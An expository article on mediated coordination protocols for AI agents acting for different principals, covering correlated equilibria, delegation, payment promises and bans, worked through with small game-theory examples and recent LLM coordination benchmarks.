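# Mediated coordination protocols for AI agents: selecting cooperative outcomes that the agents have reason to keep

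## The coordination problem and the basic protocol

A mediated coordination protocol is a procedure in which a third party, the mediator, helps several decision-makers choose a joint course of action. The mediator collects what each of them privately knows, works out a plan for the group, and then either tells each one its part or carries out the plan for those who have signed up. Economists have studied such protocols since the 1970s. More recently, computer scientists have proposed them for AI agents that work for different owners, such as two companies whose software negotiates a contract. The person or organisation that an agent serves is its principal, and the agent is the principal's delegate. Principals need not share any goals, and none of them can give orders to another's delegate, so a mediator is useful only if each side has its own reason to go along.

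### Two formats, three equilibria

A game, in the technical sense, consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff for every player at every combination of actions. The payoff is a number that measures how good the result is for that player, including costs. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz give an example with two principals who must each choose a message format for their negotiating agents, either free-form language (L) or a structured protocol (S). Principal 1 has a powerful proprietary model and gains more from free-form language. Principal 2 runs a more limited open-source model, spends more to process language, and prefers the structured protocol. If the formats differ, the agents cannot work together properly and both principals lose.

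| | Principal 2 picks L | Principal 2 picks S |
|---|---|---|
| Principal 1 picks L | 5, 3 | −2, −2 |
| Principal 1 picks S | −2, −2 | 3, 5 |

Each cell gives principal 1's payoff and then principal 2's. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Both principals picking L is a Nash equilibrium because switching alone would lower principal 1's payoff from 5 to −2 and principal 2's from 3 to −2. Both picking S is another, for the same reason. Welfare, the sum of the payoffs, is 8 in either case. The principals both want to pick the same option but disagree about which one, a pattern game theorists call the Battle of the Sexes.

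There is a third equilibrium, called "mixed" because each principal chooses at random. Suppose principal 1 picks L with probability p. Principal 2 then expects 3p − 2(1 − p) from L and −2p + 5(1 − p) from S, and the two are equal when p = 7/12. By the same reasoning, principal 1 is indifferent when principal 2 picks L with probability 5/12. At those probabilities neither principal can gain by changing strategy, so this is also a Nash equilibrium. The formats differ with probability (7/12)² + (5/12)² = 74/144, about 51% of the time, and each principal expects only 11/12. Welfare drops from 8 to 11/6. Yet this is the only one of the three equilibria that treats the principals alike, and two strangers with no way to talk and no custom to follow could well end up there.

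They could also do worse. Principal 1 may deploy an agent that always plays L, expecting the L equilibrium, while principal 2 deploys one that always plays S, expecting the other. Each agent plays its part in a Nash equilibrium, but the two equilibria are different, so both principals get −2 every time.

### Agents built apart

Clifton (2020) worried about that last case in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, a post that models the release of AI systems as a game between their principals. Each principal chooses an agent, which is a learning algorithm that turns everything observed so far into a next action. The principals deploy their agents simultaneously, and the agents then act indefinitely. Each principal's payoff is its agent's long-run reward, which depends on what the others deployed. Clifton assumes that every agent pursues what its principal values,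 so any remaining failure is a failure of coordination. A set of agents is in equilibrium if no principal would do better by deploying a different agent, given what the others deployed. The ideal set of agents is in equilibrium and also does best by some measure of welfare that all the principals accept.

The trouble is how many equilibria such a game has. Results known as folk theorems imply that when sufficiently patient players repeat a game without end, almost any division of the long-run payoffs can be an equilibrium, provided it leaves each player better off than it could make itself alone. The threat of long punishment keeps everyone in line. If the two principals above met every day, always using L would be an equilibrium, and so would always using S, taking turns, or using L two days out of three. Two developers could each train a population of agents until its behaviour settled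 into something fair and stable, and the populations could still clash on first meeting. Testing either population against itself would not reveal the problem. (Conflicting beliefs about what the other side privately knows can do similar damage.)

Clifton lists several ways the principals could avoid the coordination problem. They could build a single agent together, which removes the problem but requires more trust than rivals usually have. They could agree in detail on which agents each will deploy. Or they could agree only on a procedure for choosing among equilibria when the stakes are high. Agreeing on a procedure requires the least of them, and that procedure could be a mediated protocol.

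Experiments with trained agents support this worry. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, trained pairs of learning agents and then swapped partners. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which has one obvious cooperative outcome, agents that had not trained together generally cooperated. In an asymmetric game similar to the format game, where matching choices gave payoffs of (4, 1) or (2, 2), agents trained separately did somewhat worse than agents trained together, and much worse if their designers had used different standards of fairness.

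The evidence is mixed on whether language models coordinate better, as they might because they learn from much the same human text and could pick up the same conventions from it. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), a benchmark of one-shot games without communication, models were told that they were playing copies of themselves. The hosted models and several open-weight ones did better than Nash play would in most kinds of two-player game. Among open-weight models, this advantage reversed in the Battle of the Sexes, where both players want to match but each prefers a different match. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, 141 of which had the structure of the format game. Playing against themselves, the models reached a welfare-maximising outcome in an average of 47% of those 141, ranging from 23% for GPT-5 Nano to 68% for Claude 4.5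 Opus. Two players each tossing a coin would match half the time. The average was 80% in scenarios of pure coordination, where the players have no conflict over which match to choose.

Models from different companies may also assume different conventions. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) isolates this problem with a toy game. One player, Alice, sees a cat or a dog. She can signal to her partner Bob with a light, which is free, or pay 5 to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal too. If Bob guesses correctly, the pair earns 10; if not, they lose 10. "Light on means cat" and "light on means dog" work equally well, so without a prior agreement it is sensible for Alice to remove the wall and secure a net gain of 5. In one episode Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, noted that nothing favoured either reading but still chose "cat", while GPT-5.2, as Bob, took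 "dog" to be the natural convention. Telling models that their partner was an identical copy made matters worse. GPT-5.2 then removed the wall in about 5% of cases, down from about 75%.

Newer models do not clearly escape this problem. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2. This is not very surprising, because when two conventions are equally good, reasoning cannot reveal which one a stranger has picked. It can at best show that nothing has settled the choice yet, and something outside the two agents then has to settle it. Hayler and colleagues propose giving all the agents a short text of coordination principles beforehand. A mediator can instead settle the choice case by case.

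### What a coin can do

Suppose a mediator tosses a fair coin and tells both principals to use L on heads and S on tails. If they comply, they never mismatch. Each gets 5 half the time and 3 the other half, an average of 4, which brings welfare back to 8. On tails, principal 1 expects principal 2 to use S, so following the advice yields 3 and using L yields −2. Principal 2 faces the same choice on heads, with L and S swapped. Madmon and Tennenholtz call the plan self-enforcing because the players keep to it out of their own interest, with no outside party to punish a breach.

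The coin also resolves the dispute over who gives way, because the game is symmetric and neither principal has a better claim than the other. Stastny and colleagues point out that impartial welfare standards give no reason to object to a fair coin in a symmetric game. These standards disagree with one another once the payoffs are asymmetric.

Following the coin is best for a principal only if it expects the other to follow as well. Even sound advice is therefore useless if neither principal expects the other to follow it. The payoffs determine how confident a principal has to be. Suppose principal 1 hears S and believes that principal 2 will comply with probability x and otherwise use L. Complying is then worth 5x − 2 and defying 5 − 7x, so principal 1 should comply only if x is at least 7/12, or about 58%. If the advice is L, which principal 1 prefers, x need only be at least 5/12.

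Human players, at least, tend to follow sound advice. Forges and Ray (2024), in *'Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies'*, review laboratory experiments in which subjects received recommendations before playing small games. In games like the Battle of the Sexes, a device that picked one of the two good equilibria at random let subjects avoid coordination failure. In an experiment with the game of Chicken, subjects followed about 75% of the recommendations that were in their interest and 53% of those that were not. The second figure is a concern if players are expected to recognize a bad mediator, although Forges and Ray also report that subjects learn to ignore bad advice.

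### The four steps

The coin needs no input because everyone in the example knows everyone's payoffs. Real principals usually know things about themselves that others do not, such as what a deal is worth to them, what their computing costs, and how good their model is. Game theorists call this private information a player's type, and the full protocol begins by collecting it.

1. Report. Each player privately tells the mediator its type, truthfully or not.
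2. Compute. The mediator applies a rule to the reports and arrives at one joint plan, with a random draw if the rule calls for one.
3. Recommend or act. A recommending mediator tells each player its own part of the plan and leaves it free to ignore the advice. A delegating mediator chooses the actions itself for every player that has opted in, and its choice can depend on who else has.
4. Play. Any player that still has a choice makes it, and the payoffs follow.

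In *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?*, Dai and Merotto (2026) describe the recommending version with the same timing and add that the mediator commits to its rule before anyone reports. Without that commitment, a player would have to worry that the mediator might read the player's report before deciding how to use it.

To compute a plan, the mediator also needs to know how likely each type is. The standard theory assumes that all players share a probability distribution over types, called a common prior, and know that they share it.

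A small extension of the format game illustrates the steps. Suppose principal 2 may have upgraded to a model that handles free-form language well. With the upgrade, it gets 5 when both use L and 3 when both use S, so L is best for everybody. Only principal 2 knows whether it has upgraded. The mediator asks, and its rule is to recommend L if the answer is yes and to toss the coin if the answer is no. Principal 2 does better by telling the truth in either case. If it has upgraded, it gets 5 by saying yes and an average of 4 by saying no. If it has not, it gets an average of 4 by saying no and 3 by saying yes.

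A slightly different rule fails. Suppose the hidden fact is whether principal 2 is desperate for structure, in which case it values S at 9 instead of 5, and the mediator always picks the format with the greater total value. The mediator will pick S whenever principal 2 claims to be desperate. An ordinary principal 2 then does better by lying, because the claim gets it a certain 5 instead of an average of 4. As a result, the mediator maximises a total computed from false reports.

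A protocol with reports has to meet more conditions than the coin alone did. Truthfulness requires that an honest report be at least as good for the player as any false one. Obedience requires that following a recommendation be at least as good as any other action, and a computer can check this as a set of inequalities. The rule must also make it unprofitable to lie first and then disobey. A plan that meets all these conditions is a communication equilibrium. With a delegating mediator, players who have handed over their move can't disobey, so the main question is whether players want to hand it over.

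The protocol must therefore meet a participation condition, which is that joining is at least as good for each player as staying out. Whether it holds depends on what the player expects to happen without the mediator, and the players who most need the protocol may be too confident to join. If both principals expect the mixed equilibrium, the coin raises each one's expected payoff from 11/12 to 4. But if principal 1 is sure that principal 2 will give in and use L, it expects 5 without the mediator and has no reason to join for 4.

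These conditions do not protect people outside the game. Dai and Merotto's motivating case is RealPage, whose revenue-management software combined nonpublic data from competing landlords and recommended rents to them. This process recognisably follows steps one to three, with landlords as the players. In the class of games that Dai and Merotto study, every communication equilibrium leaves each player at least as well off as they would be without communication, and the players in their main application are firms setting prices. The theory defines welfare as the sum of the players' payoffs, which leaves out tenants. This explains why regulators take an interest in such mediators.

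### From Aumann to AI agents

The recommending mediator comes from a 1974 paper by the game theorist Robert Aumann, which introduced what is now called correlated equilibrium. This is a distribution over joint recommendations in which each player prefers to follow its own recommendation if the others follow theirs. The fair coin is the simplest case, but Aumann also gave examples where correlation does more than alternate between existing equilibria. In one that Forges and Ray retell, the best Nash equilibrium gives each player 14/3. If a device instead draws one of three outcomes at random and tells each player only part of the result, each player's expected payoff is 5. A player that knew the whole draw could not be trusted to play its part, so the mediator in step three sends each player its recommendation privately. In 1978 Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial relaxed Aumann's concept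 by letting players commit to the device before receiving its recommendations, an early form of delegation.

In Aumann's model, the players have no private information to report. Roger Myerson, in papers of 1982 and 1986, and Françoise Forges, in 1986, added a reporting step and developed the concept of communication equilibrium. They also gave designers the revelation principle: any outcome that players can reach in equilibrium through some system of messages, they can also reach in an equilibrium where they report their types honestly to a mediator and follow its recommendations. A protocol designer therefore needs to consider only plans of this second kind.

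Computer scientists took up the delegating mediator in the 2000s. In *Strong mediated equilibrium* (2009), Monderer and Tennenholtz defined a mediator as a reliable party that can ask agents for the right to play on their behalf and then behaves in a pre-specified way, but cannot force anyone to use it. They wanted outcomes that remain stable even when groups of players deviate together, which ordinary equilibria rarely provide. In *Routing Mediators*, Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz applied the idea to mediators that route on behalf of agents, and compared what these can achieve with more or less information. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) criticised earlier mediators that punish non-delegators, because they produce low welfare whenever play is out of equilibrium. It proposed a mediator that tries to improve outcomes for the agents who delegate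 without making any of them worse off.

In the 2026 proposals, language models are the players and sometimes also design the mediator. In *CoopEval* (2026), the models propose mediators and choose one by approval voting. The chosen mediator sees how many players have delegated and plays the same action for all of those who did. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) applies a similar scheme to trades in a simulated market. If both parties delegate, the mediator executes the trade and neither can cheat. If only one does, the outcome depends on the design the agents voted for. The agents are told that a mediator that cancels one-sided trades prevents exploitation but may discourage agents from using it. Madmon and Tennenholtz propose starting mediation earlier, while principals are still choosing their agents' model, prompt and tools, because that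 choice is itself strategic.

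## Deciding what the mediator may do

A designer has to settle the mediator's powers first, because they determine which outcomes the protocol can reach. A more powerful mediator makes more outcomes possible, but it requires more control over the setting and leaves the players more exposed if it is faulty or serves someone else. Most proposals use one or more of six powers, ordered here roughly from weakest to strongest.

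| Power | What the mediator needs | What the players have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending actions | A private channel to each player | That it follows the announced plan and that the others will comply |
| Disclosing information selectively | Facts that the players lack | That it keeps to its announced disclosure rule |
| Checking reported types | Records or tests that reveal a player's type | That the checks are accurate and the findings stay private |
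| Acting for those who opt in | Control of their actions, and knowledge of who has opted in | That it carries out its published rule, even when the rule hurts them |
| Promising payments | Money in reserve and a view of everyone's actions | That it will pay when it owes |
| Banning options | Control of the platform or the tools | That it bans the right things, since nobody can opt out |

### Advice and information

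Recommendations were enough in the format game, where the principals only had to agree on which equilibrium to play. They fail when the good outcome is not an equilibrium at all. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which *CoopEval* uses with these payoffs:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Player 1 defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

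Defecting gives a player a payoff 1 higher than cooperating, whatever the other player does, so it is strictly dominant. Suppose a mediator recommends cooperation to a player who thinks the other will cooperate with probability q. The player's expected payoff is 2q from obeying and 3q + (1 − q) = 2q + 1 from defecting. Defecting is better for any q, so the only advice either player will follow is to defect.

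This argument assumes that neither player's choice can influence the other's. *Implementation without commitment in moral hazard environments* (2013) characterises the outcomes players can reach without repetition, payments or binding agreements when a mediator may also arrange the order of moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the mediator could secretly pick one player at random to go first, tell it to cooperate, watch what it does, and then tell the other player to copy that move. A player who hears "cooperate" does not know whether it is first or second. If it defects, it gets 1 when it is first, because the other player then defects too, and 3 when it is second. The average is 2, the same as for obeying, so cooperation is barely self-enforcing. It would fail if the lone defector got 3.1, or if the players could work out who was moving first.

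A mediator that knows something the players do not can also influence them by choosing what to reveal. Suppose an inspector audits a quarter of all rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma and fines every defector 3 in those rounds, and only the mediator knows which rounds are audited. A player who defects then gains 1 in an ordinary round and loses 2 in an audited one. If the mediator stays silent, defecting still gains 1/4 on average, so both players always defect and average 0.25 after fines. If it reveals every audit, they cooperate only in the audited rounds and average 1.25. It does best by recommending cooperation in every audited round and in two-thirds of the others. A player who hears "cooperate" then puts the chance of an audit at 1/3, which is just high enough that defecting gains nothing on average. The players cooperate three-quarters of the time and average 1.75.

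Here the players benefit from not knowing everything, but that depends on the mediator's goal. In an example from Madmon and Tennenholtz, several companies each set a parameter of their agents, such as how exploratory they should be, and want it to match a user preference that only the platform can see. The platform also wants the agents to differ from one another. Its best policy is to add random noise to each company's recommendation, with the noise canceling out when the recommendations are averaged. The companies comply because the recommendation is their best guide to the user's preference, but each would be better off if the platform told it the preference.

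### Checking what players report

Kearns, Pai and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Mediators in Large Games*, call a mediator strong if it can verify the types of the players who use it, and weak if it must rely on what they report. Players may refuse to use either kind of mediator, or use it and ignore its advice. In the format game, a strong mediator would stop an ordinary principal 2 from claiming to be desperate for structure, perhaps by inspecting its computing bills.

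Verification does not by itself make players join. In a natural design, the mediator collects everyone's true type, computes an equilibrium of the game they face, and recommends it. A player that opts out changes the mediator's input, so the mediator may compute an equilibrium of the wrong game, or switch to another equilibrium that the absent player likes better.

Kearns and colleagues solve this for large games, in which no player's action has much effect on any other player's payoff. Their mediator computes its advice so that one player's report hardly changes what it tells the others. With a strong mediator, each player then does nearly as well as it can by opting in and obeying, in any large game and without a common prior. With a weak mediator, they obtain a similar result for large congestion games, in which payoffs depend on how many players choose each option, as when drivers choose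 roads. In these games, honest reporting is also nearly optimal.

These guarantees get stronger as the number of players grows, so they offer little to two companies negotiating a contract. The designer also cannot control which equilibrium the strong mediator finds.

### Acting for players who opt in

A delegating mediator can achieve cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma even when the players move at the same time. Suppose it publishes a rule that it will cooperate on behalf of both players if both delegate, but defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone.

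| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects | Player 2 delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| Player 1 defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Player 1 delegates | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the other player cooperates, delegating and defecting both yield 3, and if the other defects, both yield 1. If the other delegates, delegating yields 2 and defecting yields 1. Delegating therefore never does worse than defecting and sometimes does better, and it always does better than cooperating. Unlike a principal following the coin toss, a player has reason to delegate without being confident about what the other will do. But universal defection remains an equilibrium, because a player who is certain that the other will defect gets 1 by either delegating or defecting.

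A theorem in *CoopEval* applies to any game with finitely many players and actions. If every player strictly prefers some combination of actions to a Nash equilibrium of the game, then a mediator allows the players to reach that combination's payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium. This is a set of strategies that form an equilibrium from every point in the game onward, including points that play would never reach.

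The proof constructs a mediator that plays a if everyone delegates and otherwise plays the s\* action for each player that did delegate. A player that expects all the others to delegate does better by delegating too. If it stays out, the mediator plays s\* for the others, and since s\* is an equilibrium, the player gets at most its s\* payoff. If it delegates, it gets its payoff from a, which is higher. The proof also covers *CoopEval*'s proposal and voting stages. Every player proposes this mediator, approves no other, and plays s\* if a different one wins. No player gains by departing from that plan.

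The outcomes a mediator can deliver depend on its fallback. In the format game, both principals prefer either matched outcome to the mixed equilibrium, so a mediator with that equilibrium as its fallback can deliver L, S, or a coin toss between them. If the fallback is L, principal 1 already gets its best payoff, so the mediator cannot offer it an improvement.

In symmetric games, where the players are interchangeable, delegation can always reach the highest possible welfare, a result that *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) credits to Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009). For example, the mediator can assign the roles in the best outcome at random, so that each player expects an equal share of the maximum welfare. If anyone stays out, the mediator can fall back on an equilibrium in which all players behave alike and earn the same, which every symmetric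 game has. Players cannot earn more than an equal share of the maximum welfare in that equilibrium, so none of them gains by staying out.

With more than two players, the mediator needs a rule for what to do when only some of them join. In *CoopEval*'s three-player public goods game, a player who contributes gives up 1, and every player receives 0.5. Everyone gets 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. If the mediator kept contributing for two members after the third stayed out, the outsider would get 2, which is more than the 1.5 from joining. The mediator therefore has to stop contributing when anyone is missing, so a single holdout makes everyone lose the gain from cooperating. Ivanov and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained a mediator by reinforcement learning. If the mediator learned only to maximise welfare, agents could refuse to join, sometimes to exploit those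 that had. Adding constraints that accounted for the agents' incentives solved the problem.

Players can also leave as a group. Monderer and Tennenholtz introduced the strong mediated equilibrium, a plan under which everybody delegates and no group can make all its members better off by leaving together and coordinating. ("Strong" here refers to groups, not to verifying types.) A voting example from Peleg and Procaccia (2020), in *Mediators and Truthful Voting*, shows how demanding this is. Five agents choose among four alternatives, and the one with the most votes wins. The mediator can deter any single agent from leaving by casting the other four votes for whatever that agent likes least. But if three agents leave and vote for the same alternative, they win, and the mediator cannot punish them with the two remaining votes. Peleg and Procaccia also construct voting rules under which a mediator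 can deter groups.

How hard a mediator can punish depends on what it sees. Peleg and Procaccia distinguish simple mediators, which know only who has stayed out, from informed mediators, which also see what the outsiders do, as a router does when it sees their traffic. Suppose that in the format game principal 2 has joined and principal 1 has not. A simple mediator can hold principal 1's expected payoff to 11/12 by choosing L for principal 2 with probability 5/12. An informed mediator can hold that payoff to −2 by always choosing the opposite format to principal 1's.

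If principal 1 refuses the coin toss because it expects principal 2 to give in and use L, either threat would persuade it to join, since it would now get at most 11/12 by holding out and 4 by joining. But carrying out the threat could leave principal 2 with as little as 1/12 under a simple mediator, when it would have got 3 by giving in. Principal 2 therefore has to authorise the mediator to act against principal 2's immediate interests, and principal 1 has to believe that the mediator will do so.

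### Free to join, then bound

Ivanov and colleagues describe the behaviour that emerges under their mediator as an equilibrium by design, because agents act in their own interest and can always decline to commit. That description fits the decision to join, but not what happens afterwards. Once both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma have delegated, each would prefer to take its move back and defect, to get 3 instead of 2, and cooperation survives only because neither can do so.

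A plan is self-enforcing in the strict sense if each player prefers to carry out its part when it is time to act. The coin toss in the format game meets that standard. Delegated cooperation is a binding arrangement that players enter voluntarily, and it would fail if a principal could quietly override the mediator.

Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026), in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, define the difference precisely. In a correlated equilibrium, players can reconsider after seeing each recommendation. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, they decide beforehand whether to follow, and the intermediary does not react if one of them declines. Suppose an intermediary for a game of rock-paper-scissors picks one gesture at random and assigns it to both players, so that every round is a draw. A player deciding in advance gains nothing by declining, since its opponent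 will still play each gesture a third of the time. But a player that first hears "rock" knows its opponent was also assigned rock, so it will play paper instead, and the plan therefore works only if the players commit before hearing their recommendations.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a mediator that can bind players to its choices sustains cooperation only if it also switches to defection when someone stays out. Otherwise, leaving would not change what the other player does, so a player would leave to avoid giving up 1 unit of payoff every time the mediator makes it cooperate.

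Ivanov and colleagues let agents commit to the mediator for a fixed number of steps at a time, and found that longer commitments gave the mediator more power. Suppose two agents take turns doing a favour that costs the giver 1 and is worth 3 to the receiver. An agent that commits one step at a time will opt out when it is its turn to give, unless the mediator can punish it later. If it has to commit for two steps or get nothing, it will join, because it can expect a net gain of 2. A designer who relies on delegation therefore has to specify when agents may withdraw and what prevents them from acting on their own before then.

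### Payments that never happen

A mediator with money can change behaviour without binding anyone. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011) considers a reliable party that cannot change the rules, force anyone to act or impose fines. It can only promise payments that depend on what the players do. The paper assumes only that players avoid dominated strategies.

Madmon and Tennenholtz apply the idea to the format game. The mediator promises a bonus of 8 to a principal that picks L when the other picks S:

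| | Principal 2 picks L | Principal 2 picks S |
|---|---|---|
| Principal 1 picks L | 5, 3 | 6, −2 |
| Principal 1 picks S | −2, 6 | 3, 5 |

L is now strictly dominant for both principals. Principal 1 gets 5 instead of −2 if the other picks L, and 6 instead of 3 if the other picks S. Principal 2 gets 3 instead of −2 in the first case, and 6 instead of 5 in the second. Both pick L, the formats match, and the mediator pays no bonus. The bonus must exceed 5 to persuade principal 1 and 7 to persuade principal 2. It should also stay below 12, or the principals could mismatch on purpose and share the money.

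Such promises are free only for some outcomes. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that making a combination of actions dominant costs the sum of the most each player could gain by switching alone. That sum is zero exactly when the combination is a Nash equilibrium. When both players cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each could gain 1 by defecting, so the mediator would have to pay 2 every time, which is as much as cooperation adds to welfare.

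Payments and delegation work well together. Suppose the delegating mediator in the Prisoner's Dilemma also promises 0.1 to any player that delegates when the other does not. Delegating is then strictly better than cooperating or defecting directly, whatever the other player does, so universal defection is no longer an equilibrium. Both players delegate, so the mediator pays nothing.

Promises of payment can also support recommendations. Monderer and Tennenholtz show that a mediator can implement any correlated equilibrium at zero cost if it can make its payments depend on a suitable device. In the format game, the mediator could toss the coin and promise 8 to a principal that follows the result when the other does not. Each principal then does best by following the result whatever the other does, so neither needs to be confident that the other will comply.

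The agents must instead be confident that the mediator would pay. It must be able to observe both choices and have the 8 available, although it expects to spend nothing. Monderer and Tennenholtz also find that zero-cost implementation is generally impossible when players have private types, since the mediator sees only their actions. For practical settings, Madmon and Tennenholtz point to platforms that already charge for computing or model use and could adjust those prices. Open-source and decentralised systems often have no one who could make or enforce such payments.

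### Banning options

Banning an option works like putting an unlimited penalty on it. A ban is simple and needs no one's consent, but that means it can leave a principal worse off. In another example from Madmon and Tennenholtz, two principals each choose an expensive or a cheap model to bargain over a contract, and principal 2 can add a tool that looks up market prices. In the only equilibrium, both choose cheap models, principal 2 adds the tool, and each principal gets 3.90. If the platform bans the tool, both still choose cheap models, but principal 1 gets 4.62 and principal 2 gets 3.85. Total welfare rises from 7.80 to 8.47, the highest in the game, but principal 2 is slightly worse off and would not have agreed to the ban.

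If both principals consented, a delegating mediator could achieve nearly as much. Nine times out of ten, it would deploy two cheap models without the tool. The rest of the time, it would give principal 1 the expensive model, an outcome worth 3.41 to principal 1 and 4.81 to principal 2. Averaged over both cases, principals 1 and 2 would expect about 4.50 and 3.95 respectively, so both would gain. If either stayed out, the mediator would make the other's original equilibrium choice.

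Bans can also lower welfare. Madmon and Tennenholtz built a game from data on 13 older language models bargaining with one another, in which two principals each choose a model to deploy. Restricting the choice to Google's Gemini models raised equilibrium welfare by about 11%, but only if the platform also excluded Gemini 1.5 Flash. With that model available, the game had a second equilibrium, in which welfare was lower than with no ban. A different mediator recommended pairs of models and gave the principals vouchers if both complied. It raised welfare by about 30%, and the vouchers cost about 10% of the original welfare.

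### When even the strongest intermediary changes nothing

An intermediary that can act for its members and punish outsiders must still offer each player at least what that player can guarantee itself against hostile opponents. This guarantee is 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 11/12 in the format game. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg do not assume that the intermediary is benevolent, and they show how little this limit can rule out. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the intermediary could make both players cooperate half the time and make player 1 cooperate while player 2 defects the other half. Player 1 would average 1, no better than under mutual defection, and player 2 would average 2.5.

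In some games, however, the intermediary can sustain only one combination of actions, a\*. This happens when each player's payoffs can be shifted and rescaled so that a\* gives everyone 0 and the result is an enforcement game, meaning that each player can guarantee itself at least 0 by playing its own part of a\*, and the payoffs add up to less than 0 at every other combination. Any plan that sometimes departs from a\* then has a negative expected total, so at least one player expects less than 0 and will refuse to delegate. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg prove the converse, that if the strongest intermediary can sustain only one outcome, the game is an enforcement game after some such rescaling.

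In their example, two drivers can each pay c for parking or park illegally at one of m spots around a loop. An inspector starts at a random spot and tickets the first offender, and the other then drives away. A driver who parks just past another offender is ticketed with probability 1/m, so paying is a dominant strategy only if the fine exceeds mc. But a fine above 2c is enough to defeat every coordinated plan to evade payment, because two offenders would together lose more than the 2c they save, and at least one of them would be better off paying.

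Before building a mediator, a designer can check whether the game is an enforcement game, since in such a game the mediator could not improve on a\*. The Prisoner's Dilemma is not one, because mutual cooperation yields a total of 4 and the players can guarantee themselves only 2. A regulator who fears collusion can use the same result and adjust the penalties until the game becomes an enforcement game.

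Intermediaries that cannot punish are powerless in more games. Suppose two rivals compete for a prize worth 1. Each receives a share of the prize equal to its share of their total effort, and its payoff is that amount minus its own effort. In equilibrium each spends 1/4 and nets 1/4, although both would net almost 1/2 if they spent almost nothing. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg prove that an intermediary that cannot punish cannot move them from this equilibrium. The same is true of any two-player contest for a fixed prize that has a strict equilibrium, where each player's choice is its only best response. An intermediary can sustain the low-effort plan if it can make its client spend heavily against a rival who does not use the intermediary. A mediator meant to end a wasteful race of this kind therefore needs the authority to retaliate on its members' behalf.

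## Computing recommendations that agents will follow

A recommending mediator can only give advice, so it has to find advice that the players want to follow. In the format game, a coin toss between two equilibria was enough. Most games require a calculation, but a standard one is enough if the players meet only once. We assume for now that the mediator knows everyone's payoffs, so nobody has to report anything.

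### Obedience as a linear program

The mediator's plan is a probability distribution, σ, over combinations of actions. It draws a combination a with probability σ(a) and privately tells each player i its own part, aᵢ. Let a₋ᵢ stand for the actions of all the other players, and uᵢ for player i's payoff. The obedience condition is

Σ σ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) × [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over every a₋ᵢ. The inequality must hold for every player i, every recommendation aᵢ and every alternative action bᵢ. The term in brackets is what the player gains by obeying instead of switching to bᵢ, if the others play a₋ᵢ. The weight in front is the probability that the mediator draws that combination. To get the player's beliefs after hearing aᵢ, one would divide each weight by the total probability of hearing aᵢ. Dividing by a positive number does not change the sign of the sum, so the condition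 can leave that step out. A distribution that satisfies all these inequalities is a correlated equilibrium.

The payoffs are fixed numbers, so the obedience inequalities are linear in the unknown probabilities σ(a). Welfare is also linear, since it is the sum, over all action combinations a, of σ(a) times the players' total payoff at a. To find the best correlated equilibrium, the mediator maximises welfare, or another linear objective, subject to the obedience inequalities and to the probabilities being non-negative and summing to 1. This is a linear program, which standard software can solve in time polynomial in its size. A solution always exists because every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, and every Nash equilibrium satisfies the inequalities.

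Nash equilibria are harder to compute. The players randomise independently, so their unknown probabilities are multiplied together and the problem is no longer linear. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, notes that finding even one is PPAD-complete, and researchers believe such problems have no fast general solution.

The linear program becomes large when there are many players. With two players who have ten actions each, it has 100 unknowns and 180 obedience inequalities. With thirty players who have two actions each, it has only 60 inequalities but more than a billion unknowns. For a large group, the mediator needs a game with some structure to exploit, such as a congestion game. Each inequality also covers disobedience by only one player, so the program does not prevent a group from gaining by disobeying together.

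### The game of Chicken

In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can yield or go straight.

| | Player 2 yields | Player 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Player 1 goes straight | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has two equilibria in which one player yields and the other goes straight, each with a welfare of 9. In a third, each player yields with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of 14/3, for a welfare of about 9.33. Mutual yielding would give a welfare of 12, but players would ignore a mediator that recommended it every time, because a player that is sure the other will yield gets 7 by going straight and only 6 by yielding.

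The mediator can still recommend mutual yielding some of the time. Let p be the probability that it tells both players to yield, q₁ the probability that it tells only player 1 to yield, and q₂ the same for player 2. It never tells both to go straight, because a crash would lower welfare and give players less reason to follow a recommendation to go straight. When player 1 hears "yield", it compares 6p + 2q₁ from obeying with 7p from going straight, so it obeys if 2q₁ is at least p. Player 2 obeys if 2q₂ is at least p. Adding the two conditions shows that q₁ + q₂ must be at least p, so the mediator can recommend mutual yielding at most half the time.

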